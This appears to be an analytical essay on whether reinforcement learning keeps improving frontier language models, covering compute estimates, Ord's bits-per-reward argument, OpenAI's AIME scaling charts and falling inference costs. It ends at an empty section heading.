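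Some accounts suggest OpenAI also had trouble making larger runs worthwhile. SemiAnalysis writes that the company has since "fixed their pretraining problems", which implies more than a change of priorities. Redwood Research noted reports that developers were running short of good text, and thought low returns from pretraining on more text of reasonable quality would fit the public evidence equally well. You believes OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

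If RL improved models more per dollar, or chips were short, larger pretraining runs should become attractive again as RL gets more expensive and new data centers open. If larger runs had stopped producing better models, more chips would not help much. GPT-4.5's gain of about 8 ECI points over GPT-4o and OpenAI's later behaviour both count against this last possibility. Nesov infers from prices and knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which the models' training text ends) that OpenAI moved to a new and probably larger base model with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and to a larger one again with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI charged twice as much per token for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4. OpenAI would have had little reason to move to larger base models if it had found no value in them.

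### Compute used for reinforcement learning

For OpenAI's first reasoning models, the best-supported compute figure is the ratio between o3 and o1. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it showed a chart on which o3 had ten times the training compute of o1. Josh You, writing for Epoch AI, argues that the chart must show RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on it has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores around 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model with so little total compute, including pretraining, could not have reached that score.

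The absolute amounts are much less certain. Epoch thinks o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, it estimates that reasoning training for the company's models, up to the December 2024 preview of o3, took 1 to 30% of their base model's compute. For models built on GPT-4o, the estimates range from 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 150.

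Redwood Research guessed higher, estimating that o3's RL run used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. But it measured compute in GPU time, and RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so it performs fewer FLOP per GPU-hour. This difference in units may explain some of the disagreement with Epoch.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave another hint in a January 2025 essay that You quotes. He wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. At the prices of the time, hundreds of millions of dollars would buy about 10^26 FLOP or more.

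Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, disclose more. You collected three cases from early 2025:

| Model | RL compute (FLOP) | Share of the base model's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10^23 | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 1 × 10^23 | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10^20 | under 0.01% |

The DeepSeek-R1 figure is an estimate by You's colleague Ege Erdil, who put the text generated during RL at about 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so a rough calculation gives the same figure, 8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion, or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Nvidia reported 140,000 H100-hours for its RL stage, which at 30% utilization is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Microsoft's run had only 90 updates, each with 8 attempts at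 each of 64 problems. At around 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model generated about 460 million tokens.

All three models scored well on reasoning benchmarks, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra was comparable to o1, so good scores aren't evidence of how much RL a developer used. But before RL, Nvidia and Microsoft trained their models on worked solutions from stronger reasoning models. Nvidia used DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used o3-mini. Their low RL compute therefore depended on RL that other companies had already done. A company building the most capable model of its time can't do this because it has no stronger model to copy.

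RL became a much larger part of training during 2025. When xAI released Grok 4 that July, it said the model's RL was on the scale of pretraining. If the two stages used equal amounts of compute, Epoch's total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP implies about 2.5 × 10^26 for RL, roughly 400 times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1's RL. Yet Grok 4 was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose estimated totals are several times smaller. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. The comparison is weak evidence about returns to RL in general, because xAI may have had worse algorithms or training tasks.

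Nesov describes how OpenAI used RL in 2026 but gives no FLOP figure. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 probably share one pretraining run and differ mainly in the amount of RL. In Nesov's view, OpenAI releases each new base model after a little RL and adds more in later versions, until the last version nearly matches the first version of the next base model. This smooths out the jumps between base models. It also means the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 should be better evidence about RL than the improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

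### When RL compute catches up with pretraining

In May 2025, Josh You pointed out that RL compute could not keep growing at the rate seen between o1 and o3. Growing tenfold every four months means growing a thousandfold in a year, while the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. RL compute could grow faster than the total only because it had started as a small share of it.

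Suppose RL starts at 1% of the compute in a frontier training run. After t months, RL compute is 0.01 × 10^(t/4) and frontier compute is 4^(t/12), both measured in units of the original run. They are equal when

t = 2 / (1/4 − log₁₀(4)/12) ≈ 10 months

| Months | RL compute, if it keeps its pace | Frontier training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 159 |
| 8 | 100 | 252 |
| 10 | 316 | 317 |
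| 12 | 1,000 | 400 |

The last row is impossible because RL cannot use more compute than the whole training run. From about month 10, RL compute can grow only as fast as total compute, so its annual growth falls from a thousandfold to fourfold. A developer could shift compute from pretraining to RL, but if RL already uses half of the total, this can at most double RL compute.

The catch-up date doesn't depend much on RL's starting share. Each factor of ten shifts it by about five months, so RL would catch up after 5 months if it started at 10% and after 15 months if it started at 0.1%. Epoch later estimated that reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, which gives 7 to 13 months from a start at 1%. Josh You expected RL to catch up by about 2026 and thought that progress in reasoning models might slow afterward. Redwood Research reached a similar result by estimating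 that companies had enough chips for about 30 times o3's RL compute, which would allow six months of growth at tenfold every four months.

xAI appears to have reached this point even earlier, with Grok 4. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI and Anthropic have reached it. Nesov's reading of the GPT-5 releases suggests that OpenAI was still adding RL to existing base models in 2026.

You's calculation treats compute as the only limit, but companies might run out of suitable RL tasks before they run out of chips. Redwood Research thought in May 2025 that the supply of training tasks already limited RL more than compute did, though companies were expanding that supply quickly. RL may also require many trial runs to find out which problems and scoring methods work, and those runs use chips that could otherwise train the final model. However, You also says that much of the progress up to o3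 may have come from better data and algorithms, in which case slower growth in compute would matter less.

### Growth in training systems and chip supply

Once RL has caught up, both stages depend on how fast companies can build larger training systems. Nesov estimated three successive generations in May 2025, assuming 40% utilization and three and a half months of training:

| Year of training | System | Cost to build | Possible pretraining run (FLOP) |
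|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s (GPT-4) | not estimated | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s (GPT-4.5, Grok 3) | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips (OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas) | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |

The computing speed of these systems rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Most of the increase comes from spending, which grows about 2.35-fold a year, while the compute that a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold. Redwood Research also expected about 3.5-fold growth in training compute. This is below the historical rate because part of the earlier growth came from longer training runs, and Redwood did not expect runs to keep getting longer.

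The table gives each system's capacity, and companies do not have to use all of it on one model. In 2026, Nesov estimated that the year's largest models used about 10^27 FLOP, a quarter of what the Abilene estimate would allow. By that figure, the largest pretraining runs grew only about threefold from 2024 to 2026, compared with 15-fold in the two years before. Nesov's figure is also an outside estimate, but it fits the view that companies had more chips and used them for other things.

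Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived and demand surged after ChatGPT. In October 2026, it reported growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further during that time, but the signs are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

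The leading AI companies have added computing power faster than the market as a whole. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI estimates, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, with Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold a year. A shortage of chips can explain why OpenAI did not attempt a run of 10^27 FLOP in early 2025, but this explanation becomes weaker with each year of growth at this rate.

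FLOP counts alone may understate the capacity available for RL. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. The agent measure also includes memory and the connections between chips, which limit how fast a model can generate text. Hardware that generates text faster can also run more RL attempts in the same time.

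## The theoretical argument that reinforcement learning extracts little information per unit of compute

Estimates of RL compute don't measure how much a model can learn from it. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that RL gives a model very little information per unit of compute. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, while in RL it may get only one pass-or-fail reward for a whole chain of thought, which is often more than 10,000 tokens long.

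### Counting the bits

Ord measures information in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so an untrained model can learn up to that much from each token of text. Once the model knows how common each token is, it can learn about 11 bits per token. Once it also makes good use of the preceding text, it can learn only about 3 bits per token, and Ord takes this figure as typical of most of pretraining.

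As a check, he compares GPT-4's storage with its training text. He estimates that GPT-4 has roughly 10^12 parameters at about 30 bits each, or 3 × 10^13 bits, and was trained on 10^13 tokens, which gives about 3 bits of storage per token. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation counts all of that storage and nobody knows how much of it holds anything learned.

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit. If the model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, the average information in one reward is

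H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 50%, the average information per attempt is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the maximum. At 1%, a success provides about 6.64 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts, and each failure provides about 0.0145 bits because failure is expected. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits.

| Success rate | Average information per attempt |
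|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 20% or 80% | 0.72 bits |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 bits |

The model gets this information only after writing a whole attempt. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME mathematics competition, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord therefore assumes that reasoning models of that period wrote at least 10,000 tokens per attempt. For longer tasks, he looks at METR's tests, which allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read. He guesses that an attempt at a task near the limit of o3's ability takes about a million tokens of output.

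| Tokens per attempt | Maximum information per token from RL | Pretraining's advantage at 3 bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 bits | 3,000 times |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 bits | 30,000 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits | 3,000,000 times |

Ord rounds this to a gap of a thousandfold to a millionfold. The gap widens as developers train models on longer tasks, because an attempt that is ten times as long is still graded only once. RL also uses slightly more compute per token than pretraining, about 8 FLOP per parameter instead of 6.

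### Experiments with very small updates

If RL conveys so few bits, a model should be able to store what it learns in very few weights. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this in *LoRA Without Regret*. One of its RL runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which yields at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying RL directly to a base model, made 5.3 million attempts, so its rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes.

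LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on. In RL on mathematics problems, Thinking Machines found that an add-on with 3 million parameters matched the results of training all 8 billion parameters of a Llama model. When the company instead trained models to imitate example answers, small add-ons did worse than full training once the data exceeded their capacity.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the add-on to 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. Training these parameters with RL raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training them to imitate example solutions raised it to only 83%. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and Llama models needed more parameters for comparable gains. Across six mathematics benchmarks, most of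 them harder than GSM8K, training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the improvement from training the whole Qwen model.

These results support Ord's claim that RL conveys little information, but also show that a small amount can greatly improve a model. By his figures, pretraining on 10^13 tokens offers 3 × 10^13 bits, more than five million times as many as R1-Zero's rewards. If ability depended only on the number of bits, RL would have had almost no visible effect.

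### Why a few bits can be worth a lot

A reward measures whether the model's own behaviour worked on a task that matters to the developer. Much of the information in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Ord gives this example and accepts that it weakens his argument.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, uses the same point in a fuller reply. RL can bring strong gains within ten updates. At 768 attempts per update, as in the setup of Khatri and colleagues, those updates would supply at most 7,680 bits. The essay attributes the gains to RL's objective, because every bit concerns success at the task, while pretraining mixes the useful signal with corrections about countless unrelated details. As evidence, it cites the weaker results of training a model to imitate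 its own successful attempts, even though imitation provides a correction at every token. The comparison is imperfect because RL also learns from failed attempts, which imitation discards.

Morris and colleagues describe how RL separates the features that help a model succeed from the irrelevant ones, which are more numerous. Over many attempts, the helpful features correlate with high rewards, and the effects of the others cancel out. A single example solution has no rewards to show which features matter, so a model that imitates it must learn the irrelevant details along with the method.

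Pretraining's 3 bits per token also include the irreducible part of the loss. If about 5% of the loss is reducible, as estimated for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, only about 0.15 bits per token would be learnable. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning would then be about 1,500-fold instead of 30,000-fold.

RL needs even fewer bits if it mainly selects among abilities that the base model already has. Suppose a model can use two methods for a type of problem, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 30% of the time, and uses each equally often. It solves 60% of the problems. One bit is enough to identify the better method, and always using that method raises the success rate to 90%. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves more generally that choosing among N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits. Picking the best of eight trained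 models therefore conveys at most three bits, even if their scores differ greatly.

RL can select the right behaviour only if the base model sometimes produces it. A few million bits could not teach a model English, and earlier RL systems that learned Atari games from scratch needed enormous amounts of play. If RL works mostly by selection, a stall in pretraining would eventually hold back RL as well. Controlled experiments are needed to determine whether RL also adds new abilities.

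### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

Developers can keep rewards informative by choosing tasks that the model solves about half the time. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many developers keep only the training problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. Within that range, a reward carries at least 0.72 bits on average.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, measured difficulty during training because problems become easier as the model improves. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and the system discarded problems with success rates outside a chosen range, such as 20 to 80%, and added new ones until the batch was full. Compared with unfiltered RL, this raised scores by up to 12 points on one mathematics benchmark and needed fewer than half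 as many updates. Compute fell proportionally less than the number of updates, because the model also attempted the discarded problems, but Bae and colleagues report that total training time fell as well.

Raising the success rate from 1% to 50% makes each reward about 12 times as informative. That is a large practical gain, but small beside a gap of 30,000, because even a perfectly chosen task yields only one bit per attempt. Developers also can't always train on tasks with success rates near 50%. Many uses require a model to succeed more than 99% of the time, and Ord notes that training for such reliability means practising on tasks the model already does well, where each reward provides little information.

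### Partial credit and step-by-step scores

Ord calculates that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory convey 32 bits rather than one, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Even 32 bits spread over 10,000 tokens would be only 0.0032 bits per token, about a thousandth of his figure for pretraining.

Scoring each step of the reasoning could narrow the gap further, but someone or something has to produce the scores. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared step-level scores with pass-or-fail rewards in 1,668 training runs on six models. One method scored a step by having the model continue from it several times and counting how often it reached the right answer. These continuations used 91% of the tokens the model generated. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method was ahead of pass-or-fail rewards after the same number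 of updates, but it finished 14.3 percentage points behind with the same number of generated tokens and 7.8 points behind with the same training time. None of the four step-level methods beat pass-or-fail rewards at equal training time.

Denser rewards may take less compute to produce when answers are easy to check, but they do not always help. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a program checked a model's proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. Dense and sparse rewards led to comparable gains on four other mathematics benchmarks.

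A stronger model can supply feedback on every token with little compute. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applied RL to a model with 8 billion parameters, then used that model to teach one with 1.7 billion. The small model scored 79.3% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 75.9% when it learned directly through RL. When the teacher had not gone through RL first, the small model did worse than it did with direct RL. Feedback on every token reduces the compute needed to pass on abilities that RL has already produced, but frontier developers still need RL to find new ones.

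### Whether gains from RL are narrower

To reconcile his argument with RL's success, Ord suggests that RL makes models much better at the tasks they practise but does less for everything else. He cites DeepMind's Atari systems, in which training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, so a better score on one test used to mean improvement on many untested skills. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he adds that companies apply RL mainly to skills that programs can check and that the industry cares about. If so, benchmark gains would overstate general progress.

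Some of the best evidence for this view comes from *Breaking Barriers* (2025), in which Hu, Zhu and colleagues compared 18 RL-trained models with the models they started from. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points in the domains used for RL and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. In a more controlled test, they trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in coding and one in knowledge-based reasoning. Gains in mathematics and coding carried over to each other but not to law, finance or medicine. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that RL on mathematics improved performance on unfamiliar mathematics problems, had little effect on coding and science, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles.

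Other studies found broader gains. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 models and found that those trained with RL generalised well across domains, while those trained to imitate solutions often lost general abilities. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found a similar result after training both kinds of model from the same base model on the same data. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learned to predict how a computer system would respond to an agent's actions. RL on command-line sessions alone raised its prediction score by 14.2 points for command-line tasks and by 5 to 12 points for software engineering, web search and tool use.

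Much of this disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. RL often generalises better than imitation on the same narrow data, but Ord claims that it generalises less than pretraining, which these experiments do not test. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that RL on mathematics preserved other skills better than imitation did, but improved them only slightly. The Qwen result shows real transfer, though between versions of the same prediction task.

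Even if RL's gains are narrow, the cause may be the choice of training tasks rather than the low information rate. Pretraining covers almost every subject people write about, while most of these RL experiments covered only one or two. If task choice is the cause, developers can broaden the gains by building more varied tasks, but this will help less if the low information rate is the cause, because every new skill will need its own compute-intensive set of attempts.

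### High costs and the slope of progress

Ord's argument is a good reason to expect RL on long tasks to need a lot of compute. A million-token attempt takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP for a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, like DeepSeek-R1. One update with 768 such attempts takes about 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP, so roughly 1,300 updates would use as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining.

Needing more compute does not by itself mean that RL's returns diminish quickly. In *How Well Does RL Scale*, Ord links RL's low information rate to the slow gains he reads from OpenAI's charts. A commenter there objected that a constant disadvantage shifts the curve without changing its slope. Suppose a benchmark score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, and RL needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to reach any given score. RL would then score 40 points lower than pretraining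 at the same compute, but each tenfold increase would still add 10 points.

The slope becomes shallower only if information per FLOP falls during training, which can happen when attempts get longer. If the length of each attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts already made, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many attempts. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of attempts, the slope on a compute chart is then half what it would be with attempts of constant length. Information per FLOP would also fall as success rates approached 100%, unless developers kept adding harder tasks.

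Better methods can have the opposite effect. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI argues that improved algorithms and more varied tasks have probably made the returns to RL steeper since o1 and o3. Counting bits doesn't show which effect is larger, so the slope has to be estimated from measured training curves.

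## What OpenAI's published charts say about returns to reinforcement learning

Ord also argues from measured results. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale*, Ord compares their slopes and concludes that accuracy rises much more slowly with RL compute than with inference compute.

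### The two slopes

Both graphs have the same vertical axis and a logarithmic horizontal axis that covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. In each graph, the points lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points of accuracy. By Ord's reading, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

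At that rate, gaining 60 points from RL takes 60 / 16.5 ≈ 3.64 tenfold increases, and 10^3.64 is about 4,300. Ord instead treats the RL slope as exactly half the inference slope, or 15 points. Sixty points then take four tenfold increases, so RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in inference compute. In general, if the inference slope is r times the RL slope, then

RL increase = (inference increase)^r

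With r = 2, tripling inference compute is worth about as much as a tenfold increase in RL compute.

Because r is an exponent, small errors in reading the graph have large effects. The table keeps the inference slope at 30 points and varies only the reading of the RL graph.

| RL graph, over a hundredfold increase | Points per tenfold increase | RL increase that matches 100 times the inference compute |
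|---|---|---|
| 31% to 68% | 18.5 | about 1,750 |
| 33% to 66% (Ord's reading) | 16.5 | about 4,300 |
| slope exactly half | 15 | 10,000 |
| 35% to 64% | 14.5 | about 13,700 |

The straight lines are also an approximation, since Ord takes them to be the middle of S-shaped curves. Fitting S-shaped curves to Ord's readings gives about 11,000 instead of 4,300. The graph is therefore only precise enough to support a figure in the thousands or low tens of thousands.

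This figure compares proportional increases, not amounts of compute, so a 10,000-fold increase in a very small RL run can still take less compute than the alternative.

The inference slope in OpenAI's graph is fairly typical. Ord finds that scores climb from 20% to 80% at about the same rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a practice version of AIME, and for several OpenAI reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. Some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly on some benchmarks. The RL slope has much less support, because OpenAI has published RL training curves only for AIME.

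### The checks on o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI's launch video for o3 showed a longer RL curve, on another version of AIME. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over three tenfold increases in compute for o1 and one more for o3. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the slope in the first graph, and the same calculation gives a figure of about 7,400.

This curve matters for the slowdown question because it doesn't flatten. Each of the four tenfold increases in RL compute produced roughly the same gain, although that gain was smaller than the gain from a tenfold increase in inference compute. However, OpenAI may have improved its methods between o1 and o3, which could have hidden some flattening.

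Ord's other check compares how many tokens the models use. If a tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance as much as tripling inference compute, o3 should match o1 with about a third of the tokens, and OpenAI's comparison of the two models shows roughly that. GPT-5 also matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. This second result is weaker evidence because OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL compute GPT-5 used, and Ord says only that the result would fit another tenfold increase. Better data or algorithms could also explain part of the reduction in tokens in both comparisons.

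Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that this is too little data for strong conclusions. OpenAI removed the compute figures from the horizontal axes, the graphs have few points, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The missing figures are less of a problem because *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a later version of Ord's essay, reproduces a copy of the o1 graphs with relative compute marked. That copy confirms the hundredfold range, but the absolute amounts remain unknown.

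Denain's objection about methods is more serious. In experiments that used much less compute than o1 did, a recipe called ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common RL algorithm, on comparable benchmarks. If OpenAI doubled its RL slope from 15 to 30 points, r would fall from 2 to 1, and a hundredfold increase in RL compute would raise scores as much as a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Denain also thinks OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently for o1 and o3, when RL was a small part of training costs.

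Ord's ratio is therefore a sound description of how o1 and o3 improved at competition mathematics. But there is no good reason to treat it as a fixed property of RL, and OpenAI has not published a later curve that would show whether the slope has changed.

### Longer answers and better answers

Ord notes that DeepSeek-R1's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over its RL training, so a rising RL curve can include gains from extra inference compute. In a companion analysis from October 2025, Ord tried to separate those gains from the gains due to RL itself by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was probably the model it started from.

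Ord first drew the trend line of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score against the number of tokens it wrote. The older model's score was slightly below that line, and the vertical gap between them measures how much better the newer model did with the same number of tokens. Ord attributed the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
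|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data and attributed about half the gain to RL and half to longer answers. They measured the benefit of RL by turning off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, but Sonnet still wrote about twice as many tokens as the older model, so the half they attributed to RL included some gain from longer answers.

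Ord's assumption about the starting model is a minor weakness. If Anthropic also improved the model in other ways, the gap at equal length overstates the benefit of RL. The bigger problem is that the effects of RL and answer length interact. Ord says RL enabled the model to use longer answers productively. If the older model would have gained nothing from writing 30 times as much, then all 34 points on MATH required RL, although 28 of them also required more tokens. The split correctly shows how much of the gain required longer, more expensive answers, but not how much would have happened without RL.

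One reader of Ord's essay similarly objected that RL can raise the highest score a model can reach, however much inference compute it uses. The reader's example was that GPT-4 would not match GPT-5 even with an enormous inference budget. Ord replied that most of the benefit of RL still comes through longer reasoning, which users have to pay for. Denain largely agrees with both. Epoch AI's reply says that models trained with more RL can do tasks that earlier models could not have done with any amount of inference compute, including many of METR's. But these tasks often need more steps, and RL doesn't seem to fit more reasoning into each step.

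Developers can also use RL to shorten answers. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics with a strict limit on answer length and gave no reward to answers that hit the limit before finishing. One model was Qwen3.5-4B, which already reasoned at length before this training. The table shows its AIME accuracy before and after RL with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

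| Tokens allowed in the test | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

RL raised accuracy by 41 points at the token limit used in training, but with more tokens the trained model soon stopped improving and ended up 22 points behind the original. Some of the gain came from finishing before the tokens ran out. With 4,000 tokens, making the original model stop and answer raised its accuracy by 9 points. A version trained with that limit gained about 35 points, so most of its improvement came from reaching answers in fewer steps. With 64,000 tokens, making this version continue reasoning did not improve its accuracy.

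The loss was much smaller on other tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model trained with the 8,000-token limit scored 1 point below the original at the largest budget, while its average answer shrank from about 38,000 tokens to 8,000. The models were small, and Zavidnyi and colleagues found no training method that kept both the full gain on short answers and the full benefit of long ones. But their results show that the split between gains from longer answers and gains from better ones depends partly on how developers set up RL. Ord's split is for an early reasoning model whose developer wanted it to benefit from long answers.

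### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Ord is concerned that users pay for longer answers every time. Denain accepts this for new models but argues that the cost of reaching any particular level of capability soon falls.

Denain's example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, used 43 million output tokens to score about 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Across tasks, Denain estimated that the cost falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives the same range for frontier models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software benchmarks.

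Later estimates are higher. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of o3, which scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents per question, a more than 700-fold drop in cost.

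These falls happen because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, shorten the reasoning, write more efficient software and buy better chips. Competition also lowers prices, so a falling price doesn't directly measure falling compute. Denain adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, which may exaggerate the trend. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as general agents.

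If a new capability needs 100 times as many tokens, its cost returns to the old level in two years if prices fall tenfold a year, or in almost three if they fall fivefold. The extra cost of any one advance is therefore temporary. But people who want the best model available keep paying extra, because by then the newest models give even longer answers. *The Price of Progress* supports Ord on this point, since it finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks depended on using more expensive models.

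RL also contributes to the falling costs. Ord himself estimates that ten times as much RL compute let o3 match o1's accuracy with a third of the tokens. A user satisfied with that accuracy therefore needs less inference compute.

### The comparison with pretraining

Ord claims that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which used to take about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggested that increasing training compute 100-fold helps about as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. With r = 2, getting the same gain through RL requires the square of the inference increase, which is 1,000², or a millionfold. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, Ord calculates that this would mean replacing every GPU with five data centers of 200,000 GPUs each.

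The millionfold figure is too uncertain to use in a forecast, because each step of the calculation magnifies the uncertainty of the one before. The slopes that Ord actually read from the graphs give an increase of about 280,000 times. If better methods made RL as effective as inference per tenfold increase in compute, the increase would be 1,000 times. One commenter guessed that RL needs the pretraining increase raised to the power of 1.5 to 2, or between 1,000 and 10,000 times the compute, while Ord's figures imply a power of 3. The exchange rate between training and inference is also uncertain, since nobody has shown that results from board games carry over to language models.

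Other commenters disputed Ord's premise that pretraining had stalled. One argued that GPT-4.5 used only 10 to 15 times GPT-4's compute, so under the old trend it should have shown a smaller improvement than earlier generations did. Another pointed out that GPT-4.5 scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench.

Ord answered that the scaling laws may well still hold, but that the compute behind the leading models was growing less than threefold a year, down from more than tenfold, and that each tenfold increase was bringing less practical benefit. He suggested that models had already trained on most books, which left material such as Reddit comments. A model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes would keep reducing its prediction error but would not become much more useful.

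The slower growth in compute agrees with outside estimates and is the same as the first explanation of the slowdown. The decline in benefit is harder to establish. Ord bases it mainly on the reception of GPT-4.5 and on OpenAI's decision to withdraw the model soon after release, but high serving costs could explain the withdrawal without any decline in quality.

### When RL stops being cheap

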